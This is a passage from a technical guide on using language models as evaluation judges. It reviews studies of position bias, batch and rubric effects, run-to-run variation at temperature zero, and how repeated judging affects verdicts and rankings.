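Norman and colleagues have the broadest evidence on general-purpose judges. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models from nine providers on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. They set the temperature to 0 and switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could.

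They measured position bias on MT-Bench by running each pair in both orders and calculating

$$|P(\text{A wins}) - 0.5|$$

where A is the answer in first position. In the invented example, the answer in first position wins 70 percent of the time in one order and 50 percent in the other, or 60 percent overall, so the measure would be 0.10. In the study it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.004, GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. A low figure for one model says little about its relatives: Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125.

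Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench, both with a test-retest reliability of about 0.99. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every repeat, so repeating the prompt can't reveal the preference. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend also checking that position bias is below 0.10 whenever reliability is above 0.95. That limit is generous, because if the judge has to name a winner, changing the order can still move a win rate by almost 20 points when the bias is just under 0.10.

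The bias figures may reflect more than a preference for one position. When a judge has to name a winner, a pair can add to the measured bias only if the same position wins in both orders, so the bias can be at most half the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. Qwen's verdict changed on 18.9 percent of MT-Bench pairs, which would allow a bias of at most 0.095, but the reported figure is 0.192. Ties may explain the difference. If a judge calls a pair a tie in both orders, position A gets no win from it, so its win rate falls below one half even if the judge favors neither position.

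The flip rates don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. On JudgeBench, Qwen changed its verdict on 36.7 percent of pairs when the order changed, while its test-retest reliability was 0.979.

The study's gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points for every judge, and the treatment of ties probably inflates this gap too. On RewardBench, the gap averaged only about 10 points, roughly what correcting for chance alone would produce.

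Order effects also vary with the material. Across the 17 judges with repeated runs, the average flip rate rose from 9.9 percent on MT-Bench to 17.3 percent on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7 to 38 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percent. The judges' agreement with the labels also varied, with Llama 3.3 70B ranking fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator can't assume that a judge's published position bias will hold for a new set of outputs.

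The first answer won most trials on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, which he interprets as a difference between the two models. Norman and colleagues found nearly the same bias for both, 0.047 and 0.050. Each judge had a statistically significant preference for a position on 24 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks, but preferences in opposite directions partly cancel in an average.

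The newest general-purpose judges seem much less sensitive to order. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers in 439 pairs, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The pairs came from CALM, a set of bias tests introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). CALM always shows the better answer first, so Lukassen and colleagues reversed half of the pairs before testing.

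The swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it changed between 21 and 37 in 100.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They're far cheaper than ordinary judges, but all eight had a position bias, even though every prompt told the judge to ignore the order. The bias was 8 in 100 for Jev and 24 in 100 for Tev1, the worst of the eight. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the bias because each answer then appears once in each position.

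### What two orders reveal and forced choices hide

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show mathematically why one order isn't enough. Their model gives each pair a preference $\theta$, which is positive when the judge leans towards the treated answer, and gives each judge a position bias $b$, which is positive when it leans towards the first place. (The letters here differ slightly from theirs.) The log-odds that the judge picks the treated answer over the plain one are

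$$\ell_{\text{first}} = 2\theta + 2b, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = 2\theta - 2b$$

when the treated answer comes first and second. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}{4}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{4}$$

In the running example, a 70 percent win rate has log-odds of 0.85 and a 50 percent win rate has log-odds of 0, so $\theta$ and $b$ are both about 0.21. Without the bias, the treated answer would win 60.4 percent of the time, close to the simple average of 60 percent. If the evaluator had run only the order with the treated answer first, they could not have told whether the 70 percent came from a better answer, the bias, or both.

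The proof assumes that position is the judge's only bias and that this bias is equally strong for every pair. In the BayesJudge prompts, Assistant A always comes first, so $b$ would also include any alias effect. The model uses probabilities, but a judge normally returns only a verdict, so the evaluator needs many pairs to estimate $b$.

A constant bias affects close comparisons much more than clear ones. With $b$ at 0.21, a judge that finds two answers equally good picks a given one 60 percent of the time when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. If the judge would pick that answer 95 percent of the time without bias, the rates are about 97 and 93 percent. Lukassen and colleagues saw a similar pattern across most of their bias tests. The typed models reversed 30 percent of the verdicts they gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9.

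Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices hide ties. Suppose the treated answer wins 60 of 100 forced choices. The judge may have preferred the treated answer in 60 pairs and the plain answer in 40. Or the judge may have preferred the treated answer in 20 pairs, found the other 80 equal and split them evenly, which also gives 20 + 40 = 60 wins. These are very different findings about the instruction, and collecting more forced choices can't distinguish between them.

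In a simulation, the researchers replaced every tie with a random winner, and their estimate of the tie probability was still about 0.1 too low after 1,000 comparisons. Reversing the order doesn't solve this problem, so the prompt has to allow ties, and the evaluator should record them separately from pairs with conflicting verdicts.

### Whether neutral names matter

Few studies have directly tested whether a judge favours the name "Response A" over "Response B", and no large study of current judges seems to have crossed alias with position. The 6-point alias effect in the running example is therefore only an illustration. CALM compares neutral aliases with the names of real models, so it tests the effect of labels that name an author.

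Research on multiple-choice questions has looked more closely at whether bias comes from an option's letter or its position, but hasn't settled the question. *GYROval* cites some experiments in which the letter mattered more than the position, and others that found a preference for later options. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated a common test that shuffles the options together with their letters, and found that the results varied too much between models to rule out either cause. When the researchers then replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, the bias changed unpredictably, so unusual aliases are not a safe substitute for shuffling.

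More recent experiments with typed decision models suggest that some option names change decisions much more often than others. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) changed the names of options but kept their definitions the same. With a model called Open-Jev, renaming the options to "yes" and "no" changed 19.5 percent of decisions, compared with 3.6 percent for "0" and "1".

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) gave the rule for each decision only in the definitions, and found that meaningful label names led to worse results than arbitrary ones. An ordinary language model showed the effect at least as strongly. The models sorted or routed text rather than comparing answers, so the figures don't carry over to judges. The results still suggest avoiding aliases that carry their own meaning, such as "Baseline" and "Improved", or "Answer 1" for an output shown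 third.

### Many outputs in one prompt

Putting many outputs into one prompt saves money because the judge reads the rubric only once. But its verdict on one output may then depend on its earlier verdicts.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge accepted or rejected the proposals one after another, in 200 batches with a new random order every time. Gemini accepted 73 percent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that came right after an acceptance. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 3.9 to 8.9 points. The simplest version of their model is

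$$\text{log-odds of acceptance} = q + s \cdot \text{previous} + c \cdot \text{opening} + u$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the proposal as the judge sees it. "Previous" is 1 if the judge has just accepted a proposal, and "opening" is 1 for the first proposal in the batch. The last term, $u$, is the judge's overall leniency in that batch. All three judges had a negative $s$, so accepting one proposal made a judge less likely to accept the next. Claude's verdicts depended on each of the previous three verdicts and on whether the proposal came first.

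Shuffling works well for finding the best proposal. Over many batches, every proposal gets the same mix of positions and neighbours, so the best one gets the highest acceptance rate as long as it is clearly better than the others. A Williams square can help slightly. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of finding the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge with a strong first-place effect, but didn't help for a judge without that effect.

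Shuffling can't remove differences in leniency between batches, because everything in a batch shares the same leniency. These differences were largest for GPT-5.4-mini, where $u$ had a standard deviation of about 1.1. A proposal with a 50 percent chance in an average batch would have about a 75 percent chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient, and about a 25 percent chance in one that much harsher. If all the treated answers go into one batch and all the plain ones into another, a difference in leniency can look like an effect of the instruction. Each batch should contain both kinds of answer, and the error bars should treat the batch, rather than the single rating, as the independent unit.

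Comparing the average acceptance rates of two groups can also mislead. Suppose both outputs in one group have a quality of 1 on the log-odds scale, while those in the other have −1 and 3, so the average quality is the same. Ignoring order effects, the judge accepts each output in the first group 73 percent of the time. It accepts the other two 27 and 95 percent of the time, which averages only 61 percent. More batches would only make the evaluator more confident in the apparent quality gap.

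Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality, one much more varied than the other. A test on the plain averages should have found a significant difference 5 percent of the time, but it did so 18 percent of the time with 30 batches and 55 percent with 150. The rate for a test based on their fitted model stayed between 3.8 and 5.5 percent.

Whether the plain average is wrong depends on the question. Li and Ding want to compare average quality on the log-odds scale, but an evaluator who only wants to know what share of outputs the judge accepts in such batches can use the plain average. Neither method shows what the judge would have decided about each output on its own. The direct way to find out is to judge each output in a separate conversation, which costs more because the rubric must be sent every time.

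## Repeating the same configuration unchanged

Suppose a judge compares the 100 stored pairs of answers under one rubric and then under a stricter one, and 18 verdicts change. If 15 verdicts also change when the judge gets exactly the same prompts twice, the new rubric may account for only about three of the 18 changes. If just one verdict changes on a repeat, the new rubric accounts for nearly all of them. The evaluator should therefore repeat the original configuration before trying another rubric or judge.

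The new configuration needs a repeat too, because it may be noisier than the old one. For a single pair, let $p$ be the chance that the judge picks the treated answer under the old rubric, and $q$ the chance under the new one. Ignoring ties, two runs under the old rubric disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs under the new rubric with probability $2q(1-q)$. The excess disagreement is the disagreement between the rubrics minus the average disagreement within them:

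$$\left[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\right] - \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = (p-q)^2$$

The excess disagreement is zero only if the new rubric leaves the judge's preference unchanged. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 under the old rubric and $q$ is 0.5 under the new one. One run under each rubric will disagree half the time. Repeats disagree 18 percent of the time under the old rubric and 50 percent under the new one, which averages 34 percent, so the excess is 16 points. An evaluator who had repeated only the old rubric would have subtracted 18 and reported 32 points, twice the correct excess.

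### What has to stay the same

A strict repeat keeps the whole configuration unchanged, including aliases and order. Yagubyan's shuffled trials are therefore not strict repeats, and his figures combine order effects with the judge's own randomness.

The judge must also generate a new reply for the second run. Some services store recent replies and return them when the same prompt arrives again, which would look like perfect agreement. The evaluator can turn off this caching where the provider allows it. Adding a random string to each prompt also forces a new reply, but then the prompts are no longer quite identical.

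Evaluators need to count replies without a readable verdict separately. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lost about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, apparently because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format with a verdict field almost eliminated the problem. If an evaluator drops such replies without reporting them, the repeat covers only the items for which the judge finished its reply.

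### Why a judge can vary at temperature zero

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a temperature above zero, the software picks each token partly at random, so some variation between runs is expected. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

Hosted judge models often return different scores when rerun with the same configuration. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as a judge with temperature zero and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws. The scores still varied between runs. OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs from its interface even with those settings.

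One likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model writes. Everything after that token may then differ, including the verdict.

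Repeated runs of a mixture-of-experts model may also differ because the model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can depend on which other requests are in the batch. With any model, results may differ if the provider spreads requests over different generations of hardware.

Earlier work documented these mechanisms in temperature-zero models. Nobody outside the provider can see which of them changed a particular verdict, so Ayyagari treats them all as hypotheses about the judges in the study. The effect of longer reasoning is also unclear, because it gives a small numerical difference more steps to grow but might also help the judge settle on a verdict.

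Yagubyan's test at temperature zero is harder to interpret. The share of trials that went against the majority fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. He attributes the remaining disagreement to the service. If he shuffled the answers here too, as in the main experiment, position bias could explain some of it.

### Ten reruns of four judges

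Ayyagari's September 2026 study is the most detailed test of unchanged repeats. Ten models answered each question in three benchmarks once. Four judges then judged the stored answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed older model. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed. For MT-Bench, two runs disagreed if the comparison between two models' scores changed, for example from a lead to a tie.

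| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The rate for pairwise verdicts ranged from 0.13 percent to nearly 10 percent, but that range may not be due to the models alone. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran all four judges through Google's cloud platform and did not switch off caching. Some verdicts changed, so the platform can't have returned stored replies every time. But partial caching would lower the rates, and it could have lowered Haiku's more than the others'. Gemini ran with the smallest amount of reasoning the platform allowed, which could have made its verdicts more or less consistent than usual.

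On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5 percent of comparisons. In the other 12.5 percent, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, which gives the overall disagreement rate of about 5 percent.

These were mostly close calls rather than single slips. Ten runs form 45 pairs of runs. If one run differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20 percent. A five-to-five split gives 25 disagreeing pairs, or 56 percent. Only about a quarter of Gemini's unsteady comparisons had a single dissenting run, and half were split seven to three or more evenly. The 40 percent figure was similar for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they were unsure about. (More runs will always find more unsteady comparisons, so the 12.5 percent is comparable only with other tests that used ten runs.)

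Unclear questions also made the verdicts less steady. MT-Bench conversations have two turns, but the judges saw each turn separately, so they saw second-turn requests such as "revise your previous answer" without the previous answer. Gemini's disagreement rate rose from 5.39 percent on first turns to 7.54 percent on second turns, and the other three judges also became less steady.

### What the reruns did to the rankings

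Gemini ranked the same models in the top one, top three and top five every time on both pairwise benchmarks. No model switched between winning and losing against the fixed opponent. Lower in the ranking, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B swapped places on AlpacaEval in four of the ten runs.

The other judges' rankings varied more, though each judge kept the same model in first place throughout. On Arena-Hard, the set of models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Haiku, with its 0.13 percent disagreement rate, changed its top five in 36 to 56 percent of pairs, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Two models were nearly tied for fifth place, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

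Ayyagari also checked 15 expected results, such as a company's flagship model beating its budget model. Most came from how developers position their models or from public leaderboards. Twelve of the 15 held in all ten of Gemini's runs, and eight held in every run of every judge that tested them.

Gemini's overall result was repeatable in 14 of 15 cases, although only twelve matched the expected result. Of the three failures, only the comparison between the two Llama models varied from run to run. In the other two, Gemini preferred the unexpected winner all ten times.

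Adding the Claude judges eliminated four more results. One was nearly unanimous. Sonnet 4.5 put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Haiku 4.5 in nine of ten runs, and the strict rule counted the tenth as a failure. The judges disagreed on the other three. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the Qwen3-235B model in all ten runs with Gemini as judge and in none of the 30 runs with a Claude judge, a disagreement that more runs with Gemini as judge would not have revealed.

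Self-preference could explain the Gemini result, but so could truncated answers. A length limit cut off roughly 13 percent of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they penalise unfinished ones. Ayyagari also chose the 15 comparisons by hand, so the eight out of 15 figure can't be used to estimate how many published rankings would survive.

### How many repeats settle a verdict

Suppose the judge picks the treated answer 70 percent of the time on one pair. Two runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With three runs, the treated answer gets the majority if it wins all three or exactly two:

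$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The same calculation for larger numbers of runs gives this table.

| Chance of the likelier verdict in one run | Two runs disagree | Majority of 3 finds it | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 42% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| 60% | 48% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 79% |
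| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repeating the same configuration quickly confirms a verdict that was already fairly firm, but it helps much less with close ones. If the judge picks each of two verdicts half the time, an odd number of runs will still produce a majority, but a new set of runs is just as likely to favor the other verdict.

In Yagubyan's data, an average of 13.6 percent of trials went against the majority verdict. If every question had matched that average, a majority of three trials would have found the likelier verdict about 95 percent of the time. In his simulations, three trials matched the 50-trial verdict only about 90 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent took 11. The rate of disagreement varied by question, averaging 2.9 percent on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6 percent on the other 15. For those 15, it took 15 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 90 percent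 of the time, and even 50 trials were not enough for 95 percent.

The 50-trial verdict is based on only a sample. If a judge picks one answer 52 percent of the time, another 50 trials could easily favour the other answer. On one reasoning question, 56 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's trials went against the most common verdict. That verdict could be the most common with only 44 percent of trials because the judge had a third option, declaring a tie.

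His judges were much less consistent than Gemini was in Ayyagari's study. Leaving ties aside, his 13.6 percent means that two runs would disagree up to about 21 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for Gemini. But he ran his judges at a higher temperature and gave them closely matched answers.

The evaluator should store the split for each pair, such as seven to three, rather than only the winner. Otherwise a pair with a nearly even split looks the same as one with the same winner in every run. Taking the majority can also exaggerate win rates. If the treated answer has a 70 percent chance of winning each of 100 pairs, it wins about 70 in a single run, but a majority of five runs gives it about 84. The treated answers haven't improved, so win rates based on different numbers of repeats are not comparable.

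Repeated scores can be averaged instead of put to a vote. In Yagubyan's experiment, repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the average gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points between two answers. If the repeats are independent, the difference between two averages of 50 scores each has a standard error of about 0.12 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.36 points.

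### Why averages hold steady when single verdicts do not

Two of Gemini's Arena-Hard runs disagreed on about 25 of each model's 500 comparisons. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. If the changes are independent and there are no ties, the standard deviation of a win rate from one run to the next is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

where $f$ is the share of verdicts that differ between two runs and $n$ is the number of comparisons. With $f$ = 0.0494 and $n$ = 500, that is 0.7 percentage points.

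This noise can reorder models unless the gaps between their scores are clearly larger. On AlpacaEval, the formula gives noise of 0.6 points for one model's score and about 0.8 for the difference between two. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 had win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent. That 0.3-point gap should reverse in a little over a third of runs, close to the four out of ten that Ayyagari saw.

The three judging runs in *ReFigBench* show the same pattern with scores. Individual scores typically varied by more than three points between runs, but each of the ten competitors was averaged over 1,000 figures, which divides that variation by the square root of 1,000, to about 0.1 points. The only competitors that changed places were two versions of MiniMax-M3, one that wrote code to build the slide directly and one that used specialised PowerPoint tools. Their averages never differed by more than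 0.13 points. For GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, the specialised tools raised the average by 3.16, 3.32 and 3.61 points in the three runs. For MiniMax-M3, they changed it by +0.04, −0.05 and +0.13 points, which is consistent with no effect.

Nine of the ten averages were lower in the third run than in the first, and the overall drop was about 0.19 points. Independent errors over 10,000 figures would typically produce a change of only about 0.05, so the judge seems to have been very slightly harsher in the third run. Scoring more figures in that run would not have removed the difference. It hardly affects the ranking, because nearly all the competitors moved together, but it could matter to someone who judges one competitor today and another next month.

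Averaging the three runs also raised the judge's agreement with human choices from 72.4 to 75.1 percent. Some of that gain may come from how ties were counted, because the second figure leaves out 39 cases where the judge's averages tied, while the first seems to count ties as misses. When the averaged scores differed by less than two points, the judge agreed with people only 53 percent of the time, so repeats did little for the closest pairs.

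Dalerci and colleagues also found steady average scores. They judged 200 outputs per task ten times, and the 95 percent intervals for the averages were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from poor ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in their ranking.

A judge can have a steady average even if its verdicts often conflict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave conflicting verdicts on 44.4 percent of pairs in one test. When they ran their full set of 650 questions ten times with the same model, the average conflict rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. The rate reflects both position bias and random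 variation, and the small spread between runs shows only that their combined effect was stable.

### Repeats do not add prompts

Rejudging the same outputs adds no new prompts to a 500-prompt sample, no matter how often it is repeated, and a different 500 prompts might have favored another model.

For a model that wins half of its comparisons, sampling 500 prompts and judging each once gives a standard error of 2.24 percentage points. Eliminating Gemini's run-to-run noise would reduce the error only to 2.12. Judging each prompt ten times would reduce it to 2.13 and take 5,000 calls, while judging 1,000 prompts once each would reduce it to 1.58 and take 1,000 calls. Using more prompts requires more stored answers, which may be impossible to get if the original experiment is over.

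Ayyagari resampled the data 20,000 times to test the two sources of error separately and together. One set of simulations varied the prompts and averaged out the judge's noise, another kept the prompts fixed and varied only the judge's runs, and a third varied both. Ayyagari counted the order of two adjacent models in the ranking as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95 percent of the simulations.

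With Gemini on Arena-Hard, three of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved when only the runs varied, and six when only the prompts varied. When both varied, the number was still six, because the judge's noise mostly affected pairs that the choice of prompts had already left unresolved. Fewer pairs would be unresolved if the models were further apart in quality. Across all seven completed combinations of judge and benchmark, varying both the runs and the prompts left at most one more pair unresolved than varying the prompts alone.

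## Changing the rubric

A rubric combines several decisions, and changing any of them can change a verdict. The table gives two reasonable options for each decision, using the fence answers.

| Decision | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and their priority | "Choose the more helpful answer" | "An answer with a false claim about paint loses, however helpful it is" |
| Scale | 1 to 7 | −3 to 3 |
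| Anchors, the descriptions of each level | "7 means excellent" | "7 means the answer mentions peeling and compares the costs" |
| Ties | A or B | A, B or tie |
| Reasoning | Explain, then give the verdict | Give only the verdict |
| Task description | None | "The user is asking about home maintenance" |

If a rubric lists criteria without ranking them, the judge has to decide which matters most. Suppose the criteria are accuracy, brevity and warmth. The first fence answer is short and warm and the second is accurate, so the winner depends on how the judge weighs the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner without stating the priority it relied on. In a controlled test, judges had to follow a rule that an answer wins only if it does at least as well as the other on each of five pass-or-fail criteria and better on at least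 one. They still picked winners when neither answer met this rule. All 577 of these picks that stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order went to the answer that passed more criteria.

The numbers on the scale also affect scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. They used four scales, converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7 and compared them with human averages. The typical judge's average was only 0.11 points off, but changing the scale alone could move it by up to 0.93 points. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because they read 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, and a 0 converts to 4 out of 7.

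*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a similar problem when the rubric's levels keep their descriptions but are numbered in reverse. After conversion back to the original scale, the new scores should match the original ones. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, they differed from the original scores at least as much as scores from a repeat with the unchanged rubric did, and usually more.

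According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), anchors work best when they describe something visible in the text. Human raters of learners' essays may know what learners usually write, but a judge given only the essay and the rubric may lack that information. Clearer wording doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without using human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

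Longer instructions can also change which mistakes a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions matched the correct answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. The judges were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, so a typical judge made about 21 errors, and the change amounts to roughly six answers.

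### Eight sets of instructions for the same answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff report no unchanged repeat to compare with either of these figures. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) repeated every set-up. The experiment used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, 253 about coding and 247 about mathematics. Each prompt had one stored answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 compared the two answers under eight set-ups, covering every combination of three two-way choices.

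- **Criteria.** Arena-Hard's own instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, correct mistakes, and consider helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity. The alternative puts accuracy first, so a correct answer beats a more helpful one that is less correct.
- **Output.** The judge either explains its reasoning before the verdict or returns only a label.
- **Task description.** The prompt either has no description or states that the task is about coding assistance, which is false for the mathematics prompts.

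The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose one of five labels each time, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other, with a tie in the middle. Yorke converted the labels to numbers from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged the two numbers for each pair. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The aggregate score is $50 + 25\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of these averages over all prompts, so it would be 50 if the judge called every pair a tie.

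All 17 main runs took place on one day in October 2026, at temperature zero and with a pinned version of GPT-4.1. Yorke ran the default set-up (Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description) three times and the other seven set-ups twice each.

The default set-up scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 in three runs. The scores are about a point apart, but on average 21.2 percent of prompts changed outcome between one of these runs and another. Between the first two, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the movement cancelled out. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete verdicts, or 26.4 percent, had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

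The 21.2 percent is about four times the rate Ayyagari found with Gemini as the judge, but Yorke deliberately picked two closely matched models. Combining the two orders also adds some instability, because a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other together count as a win. If such results counted as ties, the rate would fall only to 19.3 percent.

Even a one-point change can affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three default runs when scored by Arena-Hard's own method against published results for 27 other models.

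The table compares the other set-ups with the default.

| Set-up | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Own test-retest disagreement | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | 53.87 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
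| Label only | 49.36 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | 49.92 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | 49.74 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

### Subtracting the noise of both set-ups

After subtracting the average of both set-ups' own test-retest disagreements, the excess for the label-only set-up is

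$$41.6 - \frac{21.2 + 5.6}{2} = 28.2 \text{ points}$$

and for the accuracy-first criteria

$$26.9 - \frac{21.2 + 19.3}{2} \approx 6.7 \text{ points.}$$

Unchanged reruns would therefore account for about three quarters of the verdict changes under the accuracy-first criteria. The remaining 6.7 points have a 95 percent interval of 4.4 to 9.1, so the new criteria did change verdicts. The aggregate alone would not have shown this, because it fell by only 0.49 points, with an interval that includes zero.

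The earlier formula for a single pair, $(p-q)^2$, allows only two verdicts, and ties add a third. If runs are independent, and the default set-up gives outcome $k$ with probability $p_k$ and the new one gives it with probability $q_k$, the excess is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The excess can be large even when the two set-ups never favour opposite answers. Suppose the default set-up calls one pair a tie half the time and a win for GPT-4.1 mini the other half, while the label-only set-up always calls it a tie. The two set-ups then disagree in 50 percent of comparisons. Reruns of the default disagree with each other 50 percent of the time and reruns of the label-only set-up never do, so subtracting the average of 25 percent leaves an excess of 25 points. Yorke counts this gain in consistency as part of the effect of changing the instructions. Subtracting only the default's disagreement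 would have lowered the label-only set-up's actual excess from 28 points to about 20.

The task description had a small effect, mainly on the mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly. Its excess was 5.5 points on those prompts (interval 2.5 to 8.8) and 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where the interval includes zero. An evaluator who adds one general description to a mixed set of prompts should check that it's true of all of them.

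Close comparisons were the least stable. When a default run gave a pair an average of exactly zero, an unchanged rerun produced a different outcome 43.4 percent of the time. When the average was 1.5 or 2 in either direction, it did so only about 5 percent of the time. New instructions changed more outcomes than reruns did at every level, including the clearest wins.

### Why the label-only set-up repeats best and differs most

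In the default set-up, GPT-4.1 writes its own solution, compares it with both answers and explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the label-only set-up it writes only a few characters, so two runs have far fewer chances to diverge. This likely explains the low test-retest disagreement, although Yorke's repeats measure the variation without showing its cause.

The label-only judge also called ties in 43.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 18.5 percent by default. Of the 41.6 percent of outcomes that differed, 31.4 points were wins or losses that became ties, 6.2 were ties that became wins or losses, and only 4.0 were reversals. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would never show which output was better. The extra ties also partly explain the 4.09-point fall in the aggregate, because each tie pulls it towards 50.

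The label-only version of Arena-Hard's criteria omits the instructions to write a solution and correct errors, as well as the request for an explanation. The accuracy-first criteria allow a narrower comparison, because neither version asks for a separate solution and the label-only version omits only the request for analysis and one sentence about the secondary criteria. Ties still rose from 21.1 to 52.7 percent, so the missing explanation probably accounts for much of the effect.

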